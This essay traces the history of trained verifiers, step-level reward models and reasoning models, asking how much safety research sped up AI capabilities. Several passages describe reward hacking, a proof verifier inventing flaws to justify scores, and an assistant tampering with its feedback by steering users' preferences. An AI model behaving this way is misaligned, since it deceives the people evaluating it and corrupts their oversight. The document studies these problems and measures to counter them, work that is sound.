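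The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a different conclusion with far more training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained without a learned judge. A program compared the model's final answers with an answer key in mathematics and ran its code on test cases in programming. A separate rule rewarded the model for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training algorithm compared each solution's reward with the rest of the group:

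advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions to the kennel problem reach the correct answer, 147, and each correct solution earns 1 while each wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solutions get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Comparing solutions with each other also removed the need for a value model, a second learned model that older methods use to predict how well a partial solution will turn out.

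On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest with whole-number answers, R1-Zero's single-answer score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a vote among multiple answers raised it to 86.7%. If a verifier had then removed 30% of the remaining mistakes, as earlier verifiers did, it would have added about 4 points.

R1-Zero's solutions also grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches. Cobbe and colleagues had proposed verifiers partly because language models could not correct a mistake once they had made it. Training on checked answers produced a model that often could, without a second model to judge its solutions.

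DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and given them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, the DeepSeek-R1 report gave several reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model finds ways to score highly without solving the problem, and developers then have to keep retraining the reward model.

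DeepSeek also gave up on Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution piece by piece and explores the most promising continuations. One obstacle was the difficulty of training the value model that the search uses to identify promising partial solutions. Such a model is very similar to Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, which scores a solution after every token. So both attempts failed partly because DeepSeek lacked a learned model that could score unfinished solutions well enough.

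DeepSeek's experience may have differed from Uesato's because of how heavily each optimized against the judge. Uesato's team ran five rounds of training and restarted each from the same initial model. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates in a row, which gives a model many more chances to discover what a judge wrongly rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* makes the related point that step-level judges bring back the opportunities for cheating that checking answers had removed.

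An outcome reward model adds little during training. It learns to predict whether a solution matches the answer key, but the developer already has the key and can use it directly. The prediction is valuable when a model answers a new question for which nobody has the key.

DeepSeek's result shows that a developer could build a strong reasoning model without a trained verifier, but not that every developer did. Another company with better step labels might have succeeded with process reward models where DeepSeek failed. DeepSeek's success was also not fully independent of earlier work. Its researchers noticed that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and some of those models may have learned from human feedback or learned judges. DeepSeek's failure with process reward models in training does not contradict Lightman and colleagues, who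 used theirs only to choose among finished solutions.

Even so, where an answer key exists, trained verifiers look like a modest, one-off gain that the field has since overtaken. They got more correct answers out of the models of 2021 to 2023 than voting did, usually by less than 10 percentage points. Training models on checked answers then brought much larger gains. AI systems would probably be about as good at such problems today if nobody had trained a verifier to choose among answers.

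### Proofs and other work without an answer key

Neither voting nor an answer key helps much with a mathematical proof. Two correct proofs of a theorem may share hardly a sentence, so there are no matching answers to count. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that voting requires a fixed set of possible answers, but they thought it might extend to open-ended text with a good way to tell whether two responses agree.

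For tasks without an answer key, DeepSeek trained the final version of R1 with two reward models, one for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and one for safety, trained on 106,000 examples. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training against the preference-based reward risked reward hacking. In this final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its score on the mathematics examination rose by less than two points.

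That contrast suggests that learned judges matter much more where there is no answer key, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. AlpacaEval uses language models to grade responses, and the labels for DeepSeek's helpfulness judge also came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, so R1 may partly have learned to produce responses that language models rate highly.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that verifiers still matter. DeepSeek's researchers found that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often declared obviously flawed proofs correct. They therefore collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, sound proofs with minor gaps 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs 0.

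Their verifier is generative, meaning it writes out its assessment before giving a score. Training rewarded it for matching the mathematicians' scores. For example, if it gave a proof 0.5 and the mathematician had given it 0, its reward was 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

This reward had a loophole because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it cited. To close it, the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the cited flaws were real and justified the score. After they added this judgement to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's assessments, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

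They also trained the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs. About three-quarters of its reward depended on the proof and the rest on an honest assessment of it, so admitting a mistake earned more reward than falsely claiming success. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the two judges replaced all human labels. These checks used voting again, which was possible because a verdict on a criticism, unlike a proof, comes from a short list of options. A criticism counted as valid if most of the second model's assessments confirmed it.

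The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts who graded its proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. The hardest problems took a lot of test-time compute. The system began with 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times (4,096 assessments), and then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

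These results show that a system built around a trained verifier can work very well on proofs, but they do not isolate how much the verifier's training contributed. Measuring that would require repeating the whole process with the best untrained judge in place of the trained verifier. Some of DeepSeek's comparisons with other companies' models also used its own verifier to grade the proofs, which favours a model trained to satisfy that verifier.

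The obvious substitute for a trained verifier is a general language model told to look for mistakes. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. DeepSeek found that its proof-writing model was far too lenient towards its own work until it received special training. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues which found that existing process reward models coped poorly with problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general models asked to criticise each step. The process reward models in that study had probably overfitted to one kind of problem. Developers can also switch to a better general model whenever one is released, whereas they must retrain a verifier to improve it.

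A trained verifier can also be a smaller copy of an existing judge. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) trained a small generative verifier to write a reason and a verdict for each step of a solution. Its training labels came from Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model that could have judged the solutions itself. The small verifier saves computation but adds little new capability. It is also given the correct final answer, so it would not work on a question that nobody has solved.

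Step labels remain the main expense, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several ways to avoid paying people for them. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. In the kennel problem, if 7 of 10 continuations from "3 × 5 = 15" reach 147 but only 1 of 10 from "5 × 7 = 35" does, then "3 × 5 = 15" gets a much better label. This method replaces human labellers but still needs an answer key.

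*LeanPRM* trains a verifier on labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The verifier then checks proofs written in ordinary language. Lean could also make such verifiers unnecessary, because if a model writes its proofs directly in Lean, the software either accepts or rejects them. People would still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

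No such software exists for most other work. For a reply to an upset customer, a developer can ask a language model to list grading criteria, such as whether the reply apologises, gives the refund date and avoids promises that the company can't keep, and then have a model grade the reply on each one. The list works like an answer key for a single question, and this method may need no special training. But the criteria can leave out what matters most, and a model in training can learn to satisfy them without writing a good reply. DeepSeek's success with proofs is not evidence that model-written criteria work, because its researchers wrote the criteria themselves and mathematicians supplied the first scores.

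The case that trained verifiers matter is therefore stronger where there is no answer key. Voting can't be used there, untrained judges are sometimes unreliable, and a verifier that keeps improving along with the model it judges could speed up progress for as long as both improve. But nobody has measured how much better such a verifier is than the best untrained judge, as Lightman and colleagues did when they compared their verifier with voting. It is also unclear how much credit the early research deserves for this. Cobbe and colleagues' method needs an answer key to label its training data, so it could not have produced a verifier for proofs. Lightman and colleagues' step labels could have, but only by paying mathematicians to read a great many proofs.

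## Who reached trained verifiers, and when

A team at Peking University and Huawei trained a model to rank solutions to mathematical word problems and published the method 50 days before Cobbe and colleagues published a similar one. The general idea of ranking with a learned scorer was about twenty years old by then. The dates for step labels and for large-scale test-time compute are harder to interpret, because the later groups knew what the earlier ones had done.

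### Ranking before verifiers

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Its top-ranked structure is often wrong even when the right one is among its top few. In 2000 Michael Collins trained a second model to rerank a parser's top candidates. Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson of Brown University did this with the 50 best parses in 2005, and by then machine translation researchers were reranking too. Reranking is best-of-N with a learned scorer, except that the parser lists its most probable candidates instead of sampling them at random.

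Parsers and early translation systems could not write worked solutions to word problems, so researchers had none to rank. As language models improved, researchers tried the same method on freer text. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot that generated several replies and kept the one to which it assigned the highest probability, so it needed no separate scorer. That September, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published their RLHF work on summaries and also used the reward model to pick the best of N summaries. Nichols and colleagues at Honda's research institute in Japan followed with their storytelling system in the autumn.

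Next came rankers for math word problems. Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Generate & Rank*, trained one model to both write and rank arithmetic expressions, and Cobbe and colleagues then ranked solutions in ordinary language. In January 2022 Google published LaMDA, a chatbot trained to predict people's ratings of its own replies. It discarded replies with low predicted safety and returned the one with the highest predicted quality. DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced two weeks later, wrote up to a million programs for each problem. It chose among them mostly by running example tests and grouping programs that behaved alike, so it used a huge amount of test-time compute but hardly any learned scoring.

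*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced verifiers that judge individual steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then trained step-level verifiers on human labels.

| First public version | Work | What it ranked | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Charniak and Johnson, Brown University | Parses of a sentence | Model trained on hand-parsed sentences |
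| January 2020 | Meena, Google | Chatbot replies | The chatbot's own probabilities |
| 2 September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI | Summaries | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Autumn 2020 | Nichols and colleagues, Honda | Story continuations | Ranker trained on human preferences |
| 7 September 2021 | Shen and colleagues, Peking University and Huawei | Arithmetic expressions | Ranker trained on final answers |
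| 27 October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues, OpenAI | Worked solutions | Verifier trained on final answers |
| 20 January 2022 | LaMDA, Google | Chatbot replies | The chatbot, trained on human ratings |
| 2 February 2022 | AlphaCode, DeepMind | Programs | Mostly example tests and grouping |
| 6 June 2022 | Li and colleagues, Peking University and Microsoft | Worked solutions | Verifier with automatic step labels |
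| 25 November 2022 | Uesato and colleagues, DeepMind | Worked solutions | Verifiers trained on final answers or human step labels |
| 31 May 2023 | Lightman and colleagues, OpenAI | Worked solutions | The same, with far more step labels |

The later papers in the table cite more of the earlier ones. Shen and colleagues cite none of the earlier papers. Cobbe and colleagues cite the storytelling system and Shen's paper. Li and colleagues build on Cobbe's work, and Uesato and colleagues cite Stiennon, Cobbe and Li. Lightman and colleagues, writing in 2023, cite every entry from Stiennon onwards except LaMDA and AlphaCode.

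These citations are an incomplete guide to who influenced whom. Cobbe and colleagues cite no RLHF paper, not even Stiennon's, although John Schulman and Jacob Hilton worked on both RLHF and verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues also thank Leo Gao, who co-wrote the storytelling paper, for his feedback. Since this team left out its own colleagues' reward models, a missing citation in another paper is only weak evidence that a group worked independently.

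### Two rankers, 50 days apart

The papers by Shen's and Cobbe's teams are the best available test of whether somebody else would have built a verifier for mathematics. Both teams trained a scorer on candidate solutions labelled by whether their final answers were correct, and both used it for best-of-N selection, but they differed on most of the details.

| | Shen and colleagues | Cobbe and colleagues |
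|---|---|---|
| Form of a solution | Expression, such as 25 × 12 ÷ 20 | Working in ordinary language |
| Candidates per new problem | 10 highly probable ones | 100 random samples |
| Extra training examples | Altered copies of correct expressions | None |
| Models | One that both writes and ranks | Separate generator and verifier |
| When it gives a score | At the end | After every token |
| Language model | mBART, under a billion parameters | GPT-3, mainly 6 and 175 billion |

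For the kennel problem, Shen's model would have to produce (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7. To get more training examples, Shen and colleagues made small random changes to correct expressions and recalculated the result. Changing "× 7" to "+ 7" gives 28, so the altered expression becomes an incorrect example. Changing 3 × 5 to 5 × 3 still gives 147, so that expression counts as correct. They also generated new candidates after every pass through the training data, because the ranker seemed to memorise old mistakes.

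Shen's team can't have copied OpenAI's verifier paper, because it did not exist yet. Their paper appeared in a volume of EMNLP, a language processing conference with a submission deadline in mid-May 2021, so they had probably finished most of the work more than five months before Cobbe's paper came out. The conference also barred authors from posting their papers during review, so the 50-day gap between the two public versions depends partly on the conference's calendar. The real gap could be much longer or shorter, since OpenAI has not published the date of its first working verifier.

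OpenAI probably didn't copy Shen, because it would have had to do most of a large project in the 50 days between the two papers. Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers to write the first thousand problems, then worked with a data-labelling company to collect thousands more. They had other workers solve every problem again, repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers, and repeated the check on a smaller set. They also trained models of several sizes on different amounts of data, mostly three times each. OpenAI could have already had the problems and added the verifier after seeing Shen's paper, but the verifier's design suggests otherwise. Shen and colleagues found that training one model to write and rank worked better than training two. Cobbe and colleagues used two models to stop the generator from overfitting, and they report no test of a shared one, the obvious comparison for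 a team that had started from Shen's paper.

The two groups almost certainly built their rankers independently of each other. Both may still have drawn on RLHF, but this seems unlikely for Shen's team, which had no known link to OpenAI's RLHF researchers. Word-problem researchers also already had their own learned scorers. In 2014 Nate Kushman and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among equation templates. In 2015 Subhro Roy and Dan Roth built expressions piece by piece and trained a scoring function to guide the search. Kushman was later a lead author on DeepMind's paper on step labels, so this older research also contributed to the verifiers of 2022.

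On short arithmetic problems, Shen's ranker would probably have given AI systems about the same gain as Cobbe's verifier. It helped most with expressions that needed many operations, where a generator is most likely to make a mistake. Training it also took little compute. Shen and colleagues report 1.5 hours per pass through the training data on eight graphics processors, or about three days for the 50 passes of joint training.

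But an expression doesn't show the reasoning behind it, and many problems have no single expression as their answer. Cobbe and colleagues gave this as their first reason for using ordinary language. Somebody would have had to apply Shen's ranker to a large language model that wrote out its working. Shen and colleagues had already said they planned to try their method on summarisation and translation. A suitable model was also available. In June 2021 EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for anyone to use. Cobbe's system of the same size was large enough to show the benefit of a verifier.

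By the end of January 2022, about three months after Cobbe's paper, Google had the parts to build something close to Cobbe's system. LaMDA had a learned ranker, and eight days after the LaMDA paper, other Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a large model to write worked solutions by showing it a few examples. Google's researchers did not combine the two, but they could already read Cobbe's paper.

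### Step labels at DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's paper on step labels came out 187 days before OpenAI's. The two papers are much less independent than Shen's and Cobbe's. In OpenAI's paper, Lightman and colleagues call their core method very similar to DeepMind's and thank two of the DeepMind authors, Jonathan Uesato and Francis Song, for feedback. Geoffrey Irving had also left OpenAI's RLHF team for DeepMind, where he co-wrote the DeepMind paper, and Jan Leike had gone from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he co-wrote the OpenAI one.

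OpenAI may not have started because of DeepMind's paper, however. OpenAI's released data include a label dated 22 January 2023, only 58 days after DeepMind published. OpenAI had to plan the study, build a labelling interface and write instructions for labellers before it could collect that label. The projects probably overlapped, in which case 187 days is an overestimate of DeepMind's lead.

If they did overlap, it was most likely because both groups had been reading and discussing the same things. Both papers cite *Supervise process, not outcomes*, an April 2022 post in which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the non-profit Ought argued for judging how an AI system reaches its results, not only the results. Uesato and colleagues say people were already drawing this distinction in blog posts and informal discussion. So if one laboratory had not done the work, the other could have, but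 neither laboratory's work shows what would have happened if nobody had been worried about AI safety.

The paper by Li and colleagues is better evidence for that. They presented their verifier purely as a way to improve reasoning, and they published it 172 days before DeepMind published its own. Training it required no human labels for individual steps. They compared each wrong solution with the correct solutions to the same problem, looked for the first step that had no match among them, and labelled that step and everything after it as wrong.

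Suppose a model solves the kennel problem by calculating 3 × 5 = 15, then 2 × 5 = 10, then 25 × 7 = 175. The 15 appears in correct solutions, so the first step counts as correct. If no correct solution contains a 10, the second and third steps count as wrong. For problems without numbers, Li and colleagues used an existing language model to check whether two steps meant the same thing.

This method sometimes marks a valid step as wrong because no correct solution happened to include it. When Uesato and colleagues tried it on GSM8K, the error rate was 15.9%, compared with 14.8% for their ordinary outcome reward model, though they noted that the method had helped on many other tests. Li and colleagues had the idea of a step-level verifier first, but their version would not have fully replaced human labels on hard mathematics.

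Better automatic labels arrived after OpenAI's paper. Math-Shepherd, which finishes a partial solution many times and counts the successes, appeared six and a half months later, in December 2023. *LeanPRM* lists two successors: OmegaPRM (2024), which produces such labels more efficiently with a tree search, and RL Tango (2025), which trains a step-level verifier directly from final outcomes. All three came from people who could see from Lightman's results that good step labels were worth having. But Go programs had used the technique behind Math-Shepherd since before AlphaGo, judging positions by playing them out to the end many times.

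### The route from games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, combined a search through possible moves with a value network, which predicted the winner from a given position. The value network's training labels came from the results of games, just as the verifier's came from final answers. Cobbe and colleagues describe their verifier as a "token-level value function".

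Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever had already taken this route at OpenAI. In September 2020, thirteen months before the verifier paper, they trained a language model to prove theorems in a formal language, then trained a value function on the results of its proof attempts and used it to guide the search. Their goal was automated theorem proving, and a group that wanted a verifier for word problems could have started from their work without knowing anything about learning from human preferences.

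Research on games also showed how much test-time compute can achieve. In April 2021 Andy Jones, then an independent researcher, published a study of programs that play Hex, a simple board game. He found that training compute and test-time compute can substitute for each other at a steady rate. A program with ten times as much training compute needed only about a fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well. This trade-off became central to reasoning models more than three years later.

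The most direct evidence that this route led to reasoning models comes from OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Soon afterwards, three of its developers gave an interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast, in the episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown, who had built some of the strongest poker programs before joining OpenAI, pointed out that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move at once. But AlphaGo's search method did not work for poker, and he wanted a way for programs to think longer that was not tied to one game.

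Brown said the team discussed many times how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try another approach. Eventually, he said, they tried having it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and it began to do both. Lightman remembered that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that it got better each time they did.

Lightman's history connects o1 to the verifier work. He had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and his group had built several "bespoke systems" for it. He became convinced of the method behind o1 when a model trained with it outscored all of them. He did not name them, but they may well have included the step-level verifier, which his team had completed the year before. If so, o1 replaced the verifier more than it depended on it. The earlier work could still have helped by giving OpenAI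 good test problems and people who knew how such models fail.

An obvious weakness of this account is that the interview was partly publicity for a new product. OpenAI kept most of the method secret, and the three researchers did not explain what rewarded o1 during training. A learned judge may have played some part. Brown also said that the project had taken years of research, much of which had not worked out, so tracing o1 back to poker probably leaves out several other influences.

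### Who followed o1

Other companies released reasoning models quickly. The table counts days from the release of o1.

| Model | Company | Date | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
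| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

The 69-day gap probably understates OpenAI's lead, because DeepSeek spent those days knowing that a reasoning model was possible, which may have been the hardest thing to find out. OpenAI had announced that it used reinforcement learning to train o1 to think, and had published a chart in which performance kept rising with more test-time compute. Before September 2024, a company that put its best staff and computers on such a project risked getting nothing, but afterwards the problem was mainly engineering. Lightman said that people who joined OpenAI from universities might once have been surprised by how much of the work is engineering.

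The 69 days also leave out the time a company would have needed to decide to build a reasoning model. They may not measure the building time correctly either, since reports about a secret OpenAI reasoning project, then called Q*, appeared in November 2023, and some competitors had ten months to prepare before o1 came out.

OpenAI tried to slow its followers down by hiding o1's full chain of thought from users, and it cited competition as one of the reasons in its announcement. Brown compared revealing the chain of thought to giving away the model's parameters. The followers still built similar models within months, which suggests that the main secret was that the approach worked.

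Work published before o1 is better evidence of independent progress. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek described the training algorithm it later used for R1. DeepSeek had already used it to improve a small model's mathematics. In August 2024, five weeks before o1, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley published a study of how best to use test-time compute. They found that on some problems, a small model with extra test-time compute could beat one 14 times its size. Neither group had a model like o1, but both were working on the same problem before they could have learned of OpenAI's result.

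### Lead times for each component

These dates support only the rough ranges below, which assume that language models would have improved as they did. There are separate ranges for removing OpenAI's team and for removing everyone who worked on the component for safety reasons.

| Component | Lead without OpenAI's team | Lead without safety-motivated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking solutions with a learned scorer | 0–9 months | 0–12 months |
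| Step labels that clearly beat final-answer labels | 3–12 months | 6–18 months |
| Large-scale test-time compute | 2–12 months | 0–6 months |

**Ranking.** The lower limit is zero because Shen's ranker was public before Cobbe's verifier. The upper limit is nine months, counting the three Google took to publish the necessary pieces and six more for somebody to combine them. Removing all safety-motivated researchers adds a few months to the upper limit because reward models made the idea familiar at several laboratories. This range counts Cobbe's team as safety-motivated, which is disputable. If its members only wanted better reasoning, they would still be in the second scenario and the lead would be close to zero.

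**Step labels.** Without OpenAI, DeepMind would still have had the method, but it would have needed harder problems and many more labels. Lightman's team took at least four months from collecting labels to publishing, so a delay of about three months is the least one could expect, unless DeepMind was already preparing a larger study. For a world without either laboratory's safety researchers, the best guide is Math-Shepherd. Its developers took six and a half months with Lightman's paper to work from, and people who had never seen such a result are unlikely to have been faster. The upper estimate adds a year for them to become interested.

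**Test-time compute.** DeepSeek's 69 days are a lower limit on OpenAI's lead, because a company that had not heard about o1 would probably have taken longer. The upper limit of a year is a judgement. Several groups had published closely related work by August 2024, and it would be surprising if none of them had built a reasoning model within that time. If Brown's account is right, most of OpenAI's lead did not come from safety research. Safety research gets 0 to 6 months of credit, at most half of the upper limit, for the experience OpenAI gained from RLHF and Lightman's verifiers. That share is a guess, and a full account of how OpenAI trained o1 could change it a lot in either direction.

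Adding the three leads together would be a mistake. If o1 didn't need step labels, reasoning models could still have arrived when they did even if the labels had come 18 months later.

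## Whether verifier work was oversight research or reasoning research

The lead of up to 12 months for ranking solutions shrinks to almost nothing if Cobbe and colleagues only wanted a model better at mathematics. Safety researchers would not deserve blame or credit for the work just because it was later called oversight research.

A gain in capability is a spillover from safety research only to the extent that it depended on the interest in safety, however sincere that interest was. Suppose a laboratory would have paid for step labels either to improve reasoning or to improve oversight, and each reason was enough on its own. It would then have bought the same labels without any interest in oversight, so the gain is not a spillover, even if everyone on the project cared about oversight. But if the budget for reasoning would have covered only a tenth of the labels, the laboratory bought the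 rest because of its interest in oversight, and some of the resulting capability is a spillover.

Outsiders can't observe what a laboratory would have decided, so they rely on indirect evidence. The researchers' stated aims are informative, especially if stated before the results were known, since people can find a safety benefit in almost any useful result afterwards. The team's assigned job matters too. A study's design can also reveal a safety aim if the researchers made choices that would be hard to explain otherwise, such as giving up accuracy to make answers easier to check. How a laboratory uses a result also suggests what it thought the result was good for.

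### Cobbe's verifier

Cobbe and colleagues wanted a method that improved faster with scale. They wrote in their introduction that, on current trends, a model would need an exorbitant number of parameters to do even moderately well on competition mathematics. OpenAI announced that its system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, and described recognising incorrect arguments as a key challenge in developing "more general AI". Neither the introduction nor the announcement gives a safety reason for the work.

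The closest that "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" comes to an oversight rationale is its remark that people can interpret solutions in ordinary language more easily. The verifier also scored every token, which let the researchers see where in a solution its scores fell. Both features would be useful for oversight, but performance explains them just as well, because ordinary language suits more kinds of problem than bare expressions do, and verifiers that scored only the finished solution overfitted sooner.

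The verifier paper's silence about alignment is fairly good evidence that the verifier was a reasoning project, because OpenAI readily advertised alignment when it could. Three months later, it announced InstructGPT as a way of aligning language models. Researchers do sometimes leave safety motives out of technical papers, and Schulman and Hilton, who also worked on RLHF, may have had such motives. If the verifier was a reasoning project, safety research gets almost no credit for it, apart from anything the team borrowed from reward models.

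### Safety arguments at DeepMind

The evidence of a safety aim is much stronger for DeepMind's paper on step labels. Uesato and colleagues worried that an AI system rewarded only for outcomes might tamper with its feedback. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, for example, might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, an action earns no extra reward for changing what users will want later. Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar had each led a paper on feedback tampering in 2020, so the aim came well before the results.

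The team included both oversight and reasoning researchers. Geoffrey Irving had helped invent debate, a proposal for oversight in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Antonia Creswell and Irina Higgins had worked on models that reason in explicit steps, and Nate Kushman had researched word problems.

The researchers paid people to check the reasoning behind correct answers from ten systems, which could not raise any system's score. They wrote that, from a safety perspective, they cared most about mistakes that an easy check would miss. They also let a system decline to answer when its verifier gave a low score. When it skipped 30% of the problems, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. On a test of 100 problems, that means about 2 wrong answers out of 70, compared with 14 out of 100. A team that only wanted the highest score would have had no use for this. But the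 researchers also mentioned education, where a wrong explanation can confuse a student, so safety may not have been their only reason for these choices.

The researchers' response to their own results is better evidence of their aims. Step labels had barely improved accuracy and cost more than final-answer labels. The researchers accepted that final-answer labels were good enough where outcomes are easy to check, but they still argued for step-level feedback elsewhere, partly because of tampering, which they could not test with school arithmetic. They would have had little reason to do so if they had only wanted more correct answers. This was mostly oversight research, although their colleagues who studied reasoning might have done some version of it anyway.

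### MathGen and the negative alignment tax

OpenAI's paper on step labels is the hardest to classify. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk posted seven weeks after the paper, Lightman (2023) said his team, MathGen, was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. The team's core question was how to amplify the small amount of good mathematics in a model's training text so that the model could solve new problems. He presented Cobbe's verifier as an early step in this work. He gave three reasons for trying step labels: GPT-4 had become much better at mathematics, writing out the steps helped models, and RLHF was a powerful way to shape their behaviour. He turned to alignment only after presenting the results. Several people in the audience had joined for the mathematics, which may partly explain the order.

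Later accounts of MathGen are consistent with the talk. In TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, Lightman recalled that the team first aimed to improve mathematical reasoning, which models "weren't very good at". According to an unnamed source in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, by November 2023 OpenAI had merged the team with another, Code Gen. The combined group was working toward better reasoning and, eventually, AI systems that could do scientific work.

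Alignment is much more prominent in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper. Its "Alignment impact" section comes before the results. The authors include Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. Five weeks later, OpenAI put them in charge of Superalignment, a new team meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. At least some of the people behind the paper clearly cared about oversight.

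The announcement's best-known claim is that step labels have a negative alignment tax, because the safer method also performed better. On the MATH test, subtracting the score with step labels from the score with final-answer labels gives a tax of

72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 percentage points.

OpenAI limited the claim to mathematics, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the labels. A program can label final answers for almost nothing, whereas OpenAI collected over a million step labels and later discarded many of them. Lightman said in his talk that the team ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students, for slightly more than they would earn as teaching assistants. A company deciding whether to adopt step labels would count that expense in the tax, and might gain more by spending the money on a bigger model.

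Lightman and colleagues also didn't measure the safety benefit. They argued that training a model on step labels would teach it to reason in ways that people approve of, but they chose not to train the generator this way and used the verifier only to pick among its solutions. The method they argued was safer performed better when those picks were graded by final answer. Unlike DeepMind, they didn't have people check how often a correct answer rested on bad reasoning, so they didn't show that the method was safer.

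Their design choices can all be explained without a safety aim. Step labels give a verifier the exact location of a mistake, which is useful to anyone who wants more correct answers. Labellers stopped at the first mistake, partly to keep the comparison with final-answer labels simple. The purpose of releasing the data is also ambiguous. In the paper, the researchers hoped the release would encourage alignment research, and in the talk, Lightman hoped it would help people find out how powerful step-level verifiers could be.

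MathGen would almost certainly have kept working on verifiers without any interest in oversight, but it is less clear whether it would have bought so many step labels. Li and colleagues had already trained a step-level verifier purely to improve reasoning, so the idea did not depend on safety researchers. But DeepMind had just found that step labels made little difference to accuracy, which would have discouraged a team that cared only about accuracy. Both laboratories had also taken the distinction between supervising processes and supervising outcomes partly from a safety argument. Most plausibly, this was a reasoning project with oversight as a real second aim, which affected what kind of labels the team collected and perhaps how many.

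### Safety measures that rise with capability

A negative alignment tax makes it harder to claim credit for safety research. If the safer method also gives better answers, competition would eventually lead companies to adopt it even if nobody had worried about safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), named for the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety advances, examines a broader version of this problem.

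The study covers dozens of language models. It combines each model's results on general tests into a single capability score, then checks whether the models that rank highest on this score also rank highest on a given safety benchmark. For n models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 when the two rankings are identical, and is close to 0 when capability says nothing about performance on the safety benchmark. Many safety benchmarks turned out to correlate highly with both general capability and the amount of compute used in training. *Safetywashing* therefore proposes to define safety research by goals that researchers can separate empirically from general improvements in capability.

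We can try a small version of this calculation on the ten DeepMind systems whose reasoning people checked. Ranking them by final-answer error and again by reasoning error gives Σd² = 30, so

ρ = 1 − 180/990 = 0.82.

This is only an illustration, because the systems are variants of the same model and the only measure of general capability is one arithmetic test. But it suggests that even the measure Uesato and colleagues chose for safety reasons mostly improved when accuracy did.

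Some of the exceptions matter, though. The table shows four of the ten systems.

| Training | How the system chose its answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions, then rewards for correct answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Rewards for correct answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
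| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Rewarding correct answers made the first system slightly more accurate without improving its reasoning. The last two systems are almost equally accurate, but one has nearly three times the reasoning error of the other. The estimates of reasoning error are noisy, but a difference that large would matter to anyone who relied on the explanations, and a high correlation across many systems can hide it.

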